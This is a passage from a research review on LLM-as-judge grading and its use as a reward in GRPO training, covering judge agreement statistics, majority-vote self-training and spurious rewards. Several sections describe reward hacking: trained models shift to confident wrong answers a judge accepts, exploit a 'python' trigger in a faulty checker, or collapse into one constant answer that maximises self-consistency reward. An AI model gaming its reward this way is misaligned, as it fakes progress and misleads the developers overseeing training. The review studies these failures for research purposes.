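| Qwen 2.5 7B, single | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B, single | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
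| GPT-4o, pairwise | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, pairwise | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4, pairwise | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pairwise | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B, pairwise | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

In all ten comparisons, agreement was lower on the questions the judge could not answer, and a human reference restored most or all of the lost agreement. The individual figures are less certain. GPT-4o failed only about 60 of the 200 questions, so its figure of 0.16 has a margin of error of ±0.14. Yi's drop in single grading is well within the margin of error. Yi also graded poorly on questions it could answer, which is expected if being able to answer a question is necessary but not sufficient for grading it well.

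Giving GPT-4o its own answer as a reference raised its pairwise agreement from 0.78 to 0.86 on the questions it could answer, and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it could not. This fits the examiner argument, since a judge that grades against its own answer will grade well only if that answer is right. But if GPT-4o had already been comparing every answer with its own, as Chen and colleagues assume in their model, adding that answer to the prompt should have changed little. GPT-4o may therefore use other evidence when it has no reference, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure.

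The judges also accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves. The difference was especially large when they had no reference or used their own.

A reference helped mainly because it was correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together agreed with people at a kappa of 0.69 when given the human reference and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's answer, which people had verified. Kappa was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one, though GPT-4o sometimes overruled wrong references. Across all questions in single grading, even the small Qwen model with human references agreed with people more than GPT-4o did without them (0.63 against 0.47).

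The gains from references may look somewhat larger than they are, because the human graders had the same references and were told to treat them as correct. If a reference was wrong, the judge and the human graders could make the same mistake, and the experiment would count it as agreement. The professionals had checked the references carefully, so this probably explains only a small part of the gain. A more serious objection is that the questions a judge cannot answer may simply be harder to grade, and settling that requires other evidence.

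### Why an overall score hides the problem

In single grading without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on the questions it could answer and 0.16 on the rest. Its kappa across all questions was 0.47, so a reader could not detect the drop from the overall figure alone. This is partly because a capable judge can answer most of the questions in a typical test, and these dominate the result.

An overall score also gives a judge credit for telling hard questions from easy ones. Suppose nearly all answers to hard questions are wrong and nearly all answers to easy ones are right. A judge could then agree with people most of the time without reading the answers, by rejecting every answer to a hard question and accepting every answer to an easy one. It would be useless for GRPO, because it would give every answer in a group the same reward.

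Chen and colleagues measured the size of this effect. Their score is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. On factual questions, Claude Sonnet scored 0.86 when the two answers could come from different questions, but 0.74 when both had to answer the same question.

Averaging over subjects can be just as misleading. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) had judges assess other models' reasoning, with the final answer removed, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Discrimination ranged from 0.09 to 0.67 depending on the judge and the subject. A developer who knew only a judge's average might use it for a subject in which its grades are nearly worthless.

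Researchers evaluating a finished model can correct a judge's average grade with a sample of human grades. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human grades needed by more than half. In training, correcting the average would not be enough, because each answer needs its own reward.

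### Evidence from newer judges

The judges in *No Free Labels* date from 2024 or earlier. The 2026 revision keeps them because every additional model would need a new round of human grading. Chen and colleagues come closest to repeating the study with newer judges, but they use different questions and compare whole subjects instead of sorting questions by whether the judge could answer them.

Chen and colleagues worked with a system that improves a model's written instructions without changing its weights. The system normally keeps new instructions only if they raise the model's score on questions with known answers. The researchers had judges grade the same answers without the answer key, and at first did not use the grades in any decision. They also tested how many of the questions each judge could answer.

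Claude Sonnet answered 27% of five-option research mathematics questions correctly, when guessing would give 20%. As a judge on these questions, it scored 0.49, no better than chance. On factual questions, it answered 57% correctly and scored 0.74 as a judge. Four judges from other model families showed the same pattern. On the mathematics questions, they answered 8% to 21% correctly and scored 0.31 to 0.57 as judges. On the factual questions, they answered 33% to 80% correctly and scored 0.67 to 0.80.

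On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, DeepSeek-V4-flash answered 73% correctly and scored 0.76 as a judge. The other three judges, all smaller models, answered between 26% and 42% correctly, above the 25% expected from guessing, but scored only between 0.47 and 0.55, too low to be useful as judges.

Claude Haiku, by contrast, answered 54% of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, and its score reached 0.79, above the limit of 0.69 that the formula gives for that accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that differences in difficulty between questions inflated the score, or that seeing a proposed answer helps a weaker judge more. If the second explanation is right, this is another case, like the basketball scores, of a model recognising more than it can produce.

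A published test score may also overstate what a judge knows. Sonnet scored 84% on GPQA-Diamond when the researchers counted only the questions it answered. It scored 63% when they counted unfinished attempts as failures, and 55% on similar questions that it was less likely to have seen in training.

In a small follow-up, the researchers let judges decide which instructions to keep. On mathematics, the model scored 24% with instructions chosen by a judge that could not tell right answers from wrong ones, compared with 35% when the decisions were random. Each condition had only two runs, but the two ranges of scores did not overlap.

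Other recent studies fit the examiner argument but don't test it directly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. They scored between 70 and 74 points on the knowledge test, where the examiners expected more than 90%. Another language model graded the exam work, and its grades differed substantially from the examiners'. The study does not establish how many of these differences came from gaps in the grading model's knowledge of the law.

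*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested whether judges could detect faults in the work of research agents, which are models that search for evidence and write reports. Even the best judge, GPT-5.3-codex, detected only 47.5% of the faults in finished reports. Several leading models were better at detecting badly structured tool requests than claims the evidence did not support, as an examiner would be who could assess only the form of an answer.

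However, some bad grades are not caused by missing knowledge. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared judges' grades of students' mathematics with experts' grades. The judges tended to give too many marks to solutions that followed a plausible path or ended with the right result. In two of the cases it describes, the judge identified the student's main error and still gave too high a score, so a reference answer would have added little to what the judge had already found.

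## The view that training hardly depends on what the grader knows

Reinforcement learning can only change how often a model gives the answers it already produces. If the trained model never names Saigon as the capital of South Vietnam, even a grader that knows the answer has no correct answer to reward. If the model sometimes names Saigon, the fact is already in its weights, and training only has to make that answer more common. On this view, a grader with poor knowledge can still be good enough for training. Its grades need to favor right answers only slightly, because training combines many thousands of them and the errors may cancel out.

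### Why random errors may only slow learning

Suppose the trained model answers correctly with probability p. The judge accepts a right answer with probability TPR and a wrong one with probability FPR, so

average reward = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

The last bracket is the judge's discrimination. With a judge whose TPR is 0.9 and FPR is 0.5, a model that is right 20% of the time gets an average reward of 0.58, one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.74, and a perfect one gets 0.90. The average reward always rises with accuracy under this judge. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant FPR at the front of the formula. The judge's errors shrink the learning signal to 40% of its full size before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but they don't change its direction.

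Rad and colleagues worked out how discrimination affects a whole training run. When it is above zero, wrong answers gradually disappear, and grading errors mainly change how long that takes. At zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers, and below zero, wrong answers come to dominate. Their experiments showed the same turning point at zero, including on problems outside the training set.

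The theory leaves out the term that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. Gupta and Joshi point out that, with this term, a model trained on a weaker signal can settle at a lower accuracy, and longer training might not close the gap.

Some models tolerate a lot of random error. Lv and colleagues (2025), whose work Gupta and Joshi survey, reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which lowers average discrimination to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed just 30%, although discrimination was then 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

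### Errors that the model can seek out

The formula uses a fixed FPR. In practice, a judge accepts some kinds of wrong answer more often than others, and training can change how often the model gives each kind. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of wrong answers that sound authoritative and 5% of those that sound hesitant. If the model starts out giving both kinds equally often, the FPR is 0.5, as before.

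| Trained model | Right | Wrong, authoritative | Wrong, hesitant | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.58 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |
| As accurate as at the start, but always authoritative | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.94 |

The model in the last row has gained no knowledge since the start, yet it receives a higher reward than a perfect model would. The judge's discrimination has fallen from 0.4 to −0.05 because its false positive rate on the new mix of answers is 0.95. Accuracy may rise for a while before this point, since training suppresses the hesitant errors first and right answers replace some of them. The claim that errors only slow learning therefore holds only for grading errors that the model cannot learn to exploit.

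Egashira and colleagues (2026; also covered in Gupta and Joshi's survey) tested this by building faults into an accurate checker of arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the intact checker. A fault that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because the model gained too little from it. The model also has to produce a trigger such as "python" by itself before training can reinforce it.

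A grader that lacks knowledge tends to misjudge answers that the trained model can produce. If it vaguely associates Hue with "capital", it may accept Hue every time, and the trained model already gives that answer. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tried both artificial errors and a weak grader. According to Gupta and Joshi, reversing the rewards of up to 15% of groups lowered performance by at most 2 points. With a 4-billion-parameter language model as the grader, training levelled off at a best reward of 0.70, compared with 0.87 for a 30-billion-parameter grader. The comparison doesn't separate knowledge from other skills, but the choice of grader clearly mattered.

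An earlier proposal was to weaken the reward wherever a judge contradicts itself. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, had language models compare successive situations in simple games and robot simulations and choose the one closer to the goal. They trained a scoring function on these choices and rewarded each move by the change in score. If the judge prefers situation B to situation A in a share c of its comparisons, the scores fit that pair best when

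score of B − score of A = ln(c / (1 − c))

A judge that picks B over A nine times out of ten produces a reward of about 2.2 for moving from A to B, and one that picks each equally often produces a reward of zero. In a maze with locked doors, rankings that were right only 60% of the time still trained an almost optimal player after ten comparisons per pair. But the researchers inserted those errors at random, so repetition could average them out. Repetition would not correct a judge that wrongly picks Hue over Saigon ten times out of ten, and the wrong answer would get the largest possible reward.

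### Rewarding the majority vote

A model can also be trained without a judge. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most common answer as correct. They used a majority-vote reward, which gave 1 to each answer that matched the most common one and 0 to all others. They trained each model on the questions of a test, without the answers, and then measured its accuracy on the same test. The tests included AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, and GPQA-Diamond, the science test described earlier.

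| Model | AIME 2024, before → after | MATH-500, before → after | GPQA-Diamond, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The gains in mathematics were large, and on MATH-500 they were close to the gains from training on the correct answers. After training, single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were more accurate than the original model's majority vote, so the model had learned more than to repeat its usual answer. On GPQA-Diamond, where knowledge of science matters more, the changes were small.

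Zuo and colleagues explain the success on AIME 2024 partly by what they call a "lucky hit". When the most common answer is wrong, the vote still correctly gives 0 to every other wrong answer. At the start of training, the vote found the right answer to 37% of the questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct because the model's wrong answers were spread over many numbers.

The 92% is less impressive than it looks, because the model was right about 13% of the time, so a grader that rejected everything would have been correct in about 87% of cases. When the vote is wrong, it rejects every right answer and accepts only wrong ones, so its discrimination on that question is zero at best and usually negative. The useful signal comes from the questions where the vote is right, because on those it is as good as an answer key. Training on those questions may build habits that help with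 the rest, since training on one test also raised scores on the others.

Wrong answers often coincide instead of scattering when a question has four options or when the model has a false association. In the earlier example, Hue and Da Nang had three votes each and Saigon had two, so the reward would have gone to one of the two false answers and Saigon would have earned nothing. The uninformed judge in that example at least accepted Saigon.

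*TTRL* argues that success depends on what the trained model already knows. To test this, Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 by difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each part. It gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. Some of the gain on the easiest problems probably did not come from better mathematics. Before training, the model did worse on them (26%) than on problems of middle difficulty (36%), and its answers to them were nearly four times as long as they were after training. It may often have been able to work out an answer but failed to finish or present it.

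*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that continued training on the majority vote drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. Taking more samples does not prevent this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes cases where a sample misses the model's most common answer by chance from cases where that answer is wrong. A larger sample helps only with the chance misses.

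### Gains from random and wrong rewards

The most surprising evidence for the view comes from training with rewards that carry no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, varying only the reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
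| it is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the starting model's majority vote | 27.1 |
| it matches a majority vote known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| a random draw comes up 1 | 21.4 |
| it contains a final answer in a box | 13.8 |

A random reward has a discrimination of zero, so by the formula the model should have learned nothing.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a habit the model already had. In 65% of its answers it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right in 61% of these answers and in far fewer of the others (the paper gives both 28% and 35%). Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 96%. The researchers also got part of the gain without training, by making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4% to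 64.4%. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Random rewards might strengthen an existing habit because of clipping, a limit built into GRPO. In one round of updates, GRPO stops changing a token's probability once it has moved by a set proportion, such as 20%. With that limit, a token at 5% can rise only to about 6%, while a token at 90% can rise all the way to 100%. Shao and colleagues argue that this biases random updates towards what the model already tends to do. When they removed the limit, random rewards no longer gave consistent gains, and some runs improved while others got worse.

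Other researchers doubt that clipping explains the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to the model adapting to the prompt's format and recalling the test from its training data. As evidence of recall, Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a test written after the models' training data was collected, also support this explanation. Correct rewards clearly did better there than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

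Memory may not be the whole explanation either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction probably prompted useful behavior, which some of the random updates then reinforced.

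All these explanations attribute the gain to the trained model or its prompt. They support the view in one respect, since a score can rise after training even if the grader knows nothing. But this also makes a higher score poor evidence that the grader's verdicts were good. The random and wrong rewards mostly failed on Llama and OLMo models, and of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

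### Strong and weak starting points

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, asked whether what mattered was using a Qwen model or using a model that could already do the task. They measured this existing ability by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. By this measure, Qwen2.5-7B was strong at mathematics and Llama-3.1-8B was weak. Both were strong on Operation, a set of problems from a reasoning test designed to need little outside knowledge, and weak on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The table shows accuracy after training with each reward.

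| Model and task | Before | Correct rewards | Majority vote | Random rewards | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 (strong) | 40.8 | 71.0 | 69.4 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen, Operation (strong) | 27.2 | 82.4 | 56.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Llama, Operation (strong) | 60.4 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Llama, MATH-500 (weak) | 32.5 | 38.6 | 37.7 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen, SynLogic (weak) | 1.5 | 42.6 | 2.8 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
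| Llama, SynLogic (weak) | 0.8 | 21.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Bad rewards helped mainly where the model was already strong. The Operation results also suggest that memory is not the only explanation, because both models improved with random rewards even though neither could complete a cut-off Operation problem from memory.

The pattern has exceptions. Wu and colleagues class Llama as weak on MATH-500, yet the majority vote worked nearly as well as correct rewards there. On a set of counterfactual problems where they class Qwen as strong, wrong labels lowered its score by 4 points.

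SynLogic is the strongest evidence against the view that the grader hardly matters. Correct rewards raised Qwen from 1.5% to 42.6%, and only a grader with the right answers could produce most of that gain. Even on Operation, a strong task for Qwen, correct rewards raised its score over 20 points more than any other reward in the table.

None of these tasks tests factual recall. A fact that the model names in most of its answers is probably like a strong task, where a crude reward is enough. If the model names a fact only once in fifty answers, the case is probably more like SynLogic, where the reward has to pick out the one right answer. Developers have the most to gain from training on facts that the model rarely names.

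### The collapse of self-training

*TTRL* used small sets of questions. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) applied the majority-vote reward to larger sets, again with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At first the model improved about as fast as it did when trained with an answer key. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 mostly competition-style problems, its accuracy on separate tests peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, just as the reward it earned from its own votes jumped.

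After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. If all 32 sampled answers agree, that answer wins the vote and every sample earns 1, the highest possible reward, without any mathematics. In the terms of the earlier example, a constant answer is a kind of error that the grader accepts 100% of the time.

Other researchers have seen the same thing. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B was trained on science questions until it answered 0 to every problem. When asked how much sugar a solution needed, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams and then answered 0. Majority-vote training also broke down on three Qwen models in *Co-rewarding* (2025). Gupta and Joshi report that He and colleagues (2026) found that training on large datasets eventually collapsed with every self-generated reward, by about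 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that small sets escape because the model soon settles on one answer to each question. All the answers in a group then earn the same reward, so training stops changing the model. With thousands of fresh questions, the model can always earn more reward by making its answers agree more, and the easiest way to do that is to give every question the same answer.

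Damage can begin before any visible collapse. Gupta and Joshi cite Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), who followed individual problems through majority-vote training. Across three models, 21.6% of problems went from solvable to unsolvable and only 0.7% went the other way. Average accuracy still stayed level or rose, presumably because the models became more reliable on the problems they could still solve. On factual questions, a model would lose the facts it recalls only occasionally.

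Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. Checking accuracy on a small labelled set, 1% of the data, let them stop training near peak accuracy. Training only on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse well past the usual point. They also tried taking the majority vote once, from the starting model, and keeping those labels throughout. This worked about as well as updating the vote and made training much more stable, because a model that gives the same answer to every problem matches few of the fixed labels and gets little reward. But the labels are only as good as the starting model's knowledge, so if its most common answer was Hue, training keeps rewarding Hue.

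## Whether a judge's accuracy depends on its ability to answer

If a judge cannot grade what it does not know, it should grade well on questions it can answer and badly on the rest. If judging is easier than answering, the difference between the two groups should be small. *No Free Labels* found a large difference for five judges. But the questions a judge cannot answer are also harder for other models, which alone could make its grades look worse.

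*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 11 judges answered questions with how accurately they graded answers, across 21 tasks. Fourteen tasks were subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice academic test. Three were sets of grade-school mathematics problems, and four asked which of two chatbot replies was better. Each judge answered a hundred questions per task and separately graded three weaker models' answers to the same questions.

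The researchers measured grading by the F1 score, which combines the TPR with precision, the share of accepted answers that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

The table shows F1 on MMLU-Pro, as a percentage, for five of the judges.

| Judge | Questions it could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.8 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.8 | 35.3 |
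| Mistral Large 2 | 89.0 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.4 | 43.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 86.4 | 54.9 |

All 11 judges scored higher on the questions they could answer, by 32 to 56 points. But Gemma 3 4B, by far the smallest judge in the table, scored higher than any other judge on the questions it could not answer. It is unlikely to be the best grader, so something other than knowledge must affect the score.

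### How easy questions flatter a judge

Suppose a judge marks right and wrong answers alike as "correct" 85% of the time. On easy questions, where 90% of the answers are right, its grades are accurate in 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 78% of cases. On hard questions, where 40% are right, they are accurate in 0.85 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 43%.

| Share of answers that are right | Agreement with the truth | F1 | Discrimination |
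|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 87 | 0 |
| 40% | 43% | 54 | 0 |

The judge knows nothing in either case, but its grades will still seem to depend on its knowledge if it happens to be able to answer only the easy questions.

On MMLU-Pro, all 11 real judges also called more answers correct than really were, by 11 to 22 percentage points. The effect could also explain Gemma 3 4B's result. A small model fails many fairly easy questions that the other models get right, so saying "correct" is often right even on the questions it fails.

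To remove the effect, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things go together once a third is held fixed. Let G be whether the judge answers a question correctly, J whether its verdict is right, and A whether the graded answer is right. If r is the ordinary correlation between two of these, then

partial correlation = (r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²) × (1 − r_JA²))

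Suppose half of the questions in the example are easy and half are hard, and the judge can answer only the easy ones. The ordinary correlation between answering and judging is then 0.358, even though the judge's verdicts do not depend on its knowledge. The other two correlations are 0.524 and 0.683. Their product is also 0.358, so the partial correlation is zero, as it should be.

A judge that followed the examiner argument to the letter, accepting only answers that matched its own, would have a partial correlation of about 0.87 on the same questions. (This assumes that its wrong answers never match the wrong answers it grades.)

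The real judges' partial correlations were much closer to zero. Of the 33 for the three tests that Lin and colleagues discuss in detail, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. They conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer.

That claim is too strong, because two of the three tests provide little evidence about knowledge. The stronger judges failed so few of the grade-school mathematics problems that those correlations depend on a handful of questions, and the other test asked for preferences about writing. MMLU-Pro is more informative, with 4,200 graded answers per judge, and all 11 of its correlations were positive, between 0.13 and 0.29. The link is real but far weaker than the examiner argument implies.

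A judge's ability to answer a question is only weakly linked to its accuracy in grading answers to it, partly because judges often don't use that ability when grading. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% at recognising wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions they could answer themselves, even though the prompt told them to solve the question first and compare. Lin and colleagues attribute the weak link mainly to the judges' sensitivity to the answer being graded.

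### Agreement corrected for chance

*No Free Labels* measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which in single grading is zero whenever discrimination is zero. The judge in the example above therefore has a kappa of zero on both the easy and the hard questions. A judge that can't discriminate in either group can't produce a difference in kappa between them.

Even when a judge grades better than chance, its kappa depends on the share of answers that are right. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a discrimination of 0.5. Its kappa is 0.50 if half of the answers are right, but 0.20 if only a tenth are, even though its acceptance rates haven't changed. GPT-4o's kappa in single grading may therefore have fallen from 0.46 to 0.16 partly because fewer answers to the harder questions were right.

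In an extreme case, *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) reports 70% agreement and a kappa of 0.00 for grading GPT-5's answers to open-ended mathematics questions. It attributes the zero kappa to one verdict being much more common than the other. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting how often a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers, measured against known labels. These two rates do not change merely because a test contains more right answers.

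Pairwise grading is another way to avoid the problem, because every pair contains one right answer and one wrong one. In *No Free Labels*, kappa fell for all five judges with pairwise grading too, so the share of right answers cannot explain the whole result.

### Choosing between a right answer and a wrong one

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built a test, *JudgeBench*, entirely from such pairs. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. The resulting 350 pairs cover knowledge (taken from MMLU-Pro), reasoning, mathematics and coding. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge could not rely much on differences in style.

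Judges saw each pair in both orders, and a choice that changed with the order counted as wrong. A judge that guessed separately each time would score 25%, and one that guessed once per pair and kept the same choice in both orders would score 50%. Tan and colleagues also had four models try to solve the questions themselves. The table gives the percentage of questions each model solved, followed by the percentage of pairs it judged correctly.

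| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49 / 51 | 59 / 75 | 74 / 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61 / 62 | 61 / 66 | 88 / 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 / 56 | 63 / 70 | 67 / 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 / 49 | 38 / 64 | 64 / 26 |

Over all four categories, each model's judging and solving scores were close, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. Hard2Verify similarly found that the ranking of its judges matched their ability to solve problems. But in Tan and colleagues' test, a solver chooses from up to ten options on an MMLU-Pro question while a judge chooses between two answers, so 50% is a much easier score for a judge to reach. The test also covered only four models and didn't compare the scores question by question, so the similar totals are weak evidence that judging depends on solving.

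All four models judged mathematics better than they solved it, which suggests that they could find errors in written working. In coding, all four solved more problems than they judged correctly, so a model that could write a working program could not always recognise one.

Longer reasoning also helped judges less in knowledge than in reasoning or coding. When OpenAI's o3-mini moved from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest, its score as a judge rose from 69% to 90% in reasoning and from 83% to 100% in coding, but only from 63% to 68% in knowledge. These models are now old, but the pattern agrees with Davidson and colleagues' finding that extra reasoning hardly helps on factual questions.

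Tan and colleagues then built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude judged 64% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly but only 45% of its own, while GPT-4o's score hardly differed between the two sets (57% and 54%). A model is apparently a poor judge of questions on which its own answers vary. GRPO with an answer key learns only from questions where a group contains both right and wrong answers, and a model that grades itself is likely to be least reliable on those questions.

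### A preference for stronger models

A judge that doesn't know enough to decide may go by how competent an answer looks. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with mathematics problems. Two models answered each problem, and a judge had to say which answers, if any, were right. The judges were over 95% accurate when both answers were right and had the most trouble when both were wrong, as we would expect if they tended to call answers correct.

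When only one of the two models answered correctly, the judges usually picked the right answer if it came from the model that was better at the test overall, in some comparisons nearly every time. When it came from the weaker model, their accuracy was often below 20%. The difference in ability between the two models explained more than 78% of the variation in the judges' accuracy.

Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly. As evidence, they could predict 70 to 75% of the verdicts from simple features of the text, such as patterns in the order of nouns and verbs. But a judge may also prefer the stronger model's wrong answer because it reached the same answer itself, since a problem too hard for the stronger model may also be too hard for the judge. The study does not separate these explanations.

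A judge that prefers the stronger model's answers can rank models well but grades individual answers badly. The judges reliably identified the better of two models, but using them to choose between answers did not reliably raise the number of problems solved. Having the judge solve the problem too and taking a majority vote of the three answers worked better. Ranking models is of little use for a training reward, because all the answers in a GRPO group come from the same model.

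### Giving the judge its own answer

If judges are too easily swayed by the answer they are grading, a developer can have them answer the question themselves first (commit-first judging). Lin and colleagues had the judge answer in a separate step, then put that answer in the grading prompt as the reference, a method they call self-reference-guided evaluation.

Verdicts then followed the judge's knowledge much more closely. The partial correlation between answering and judging rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 values were above 0.5. Part of this increase is automatic, because a judge that compares every answer with its own will be right mostly when its own is right. A higher correlation does not mean better grades. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved F1 only for judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ on other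 tests.

The earlier example shows how the method can backfire. Without a reference, the judge accepted both "Saigon" and "Hue" as the capital of South Vietnam, and its discrimination was 0.5. Suppose the judge says "Hue" when asked for its own answer. With "Hue" as the reference, it accepts the three answers that say Hue and rejects the two that say Saigon. Its TPR falls to 0 and its FPR stays at 0.5, so its discrimination becomes −0.5 and training would favor the wrong answers.

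Even a judge well above the threshold has this problem on the questions it gets wrong, as GPT-4o did in *No Free Labels*. A developer who has no answer key can't tell which questions those are, or whether the judge is above the threshold, without having people label a sample.

### Errors that only local readers notice

A self-written reference also helps little when there are many acceptable answers and the errors lie in the details. *JuICE* (2026) tested judges on stories, creative ideas and advice written for readers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. For example, one story used the scent of jasmine to make an Indonesian city seem pleasant, but Indonesian readers associate that scent with funerals and ceremonies. Forty-four native speakers and two language models looked for cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 responses, and the researchers kept the 7,470 errors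 the human checkers confirmed.

The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 of only 0.51 at locating these errors. The six best judges found between 38% and 69% of plain factual errors about a culture, but only 19% to 31% of the places where a response left out essential cultural context. These figures may overstate how well some judges did, since earlier Gemini and GPT models had helped to find the errors. When the researchers counted only errors found by people, no judge located more than 48% of them.

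Easy cases also inflated accuracy in a simpler version of the test, in which Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether a single sentence contained an error. It was right 85% of the time, but most sentences had no errors, and it caught only 24% of those that did.

Gemma 4 31B did slightly better when given definitions and examples of each kind of error. It located 39% of the errors, up from 34%, but it also raised more false alarms, and its F1 rose only from 0.43 to 0.44. *JuICE* warns that prompting cannot make up for cultural knowledge that a model lacks. The test does not show that ignorance caused every miss. A judge might know what jasmine means in Indonesia but fail to think of it while reading a story, and the researchers did not test such knowledge separately.

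### Whether judges know when they do not know

Judges would do less damage if they could recognise when they don't know the subject. They could then decline to grade a question by giving every answer in the group the same reward, and GRPO would leave the model unchanged.

The best recent evidence is about how models answer questions. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often models guess when they do not know the answer to a factual question. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, although only one model knew more of the answers. In October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

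Knowing more does not seem to make a model more cautious. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, ten points more than Argon, but also guessed more often when it didn't know the answer. However, developers can greatly change this guessing rate from one model to the next. On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

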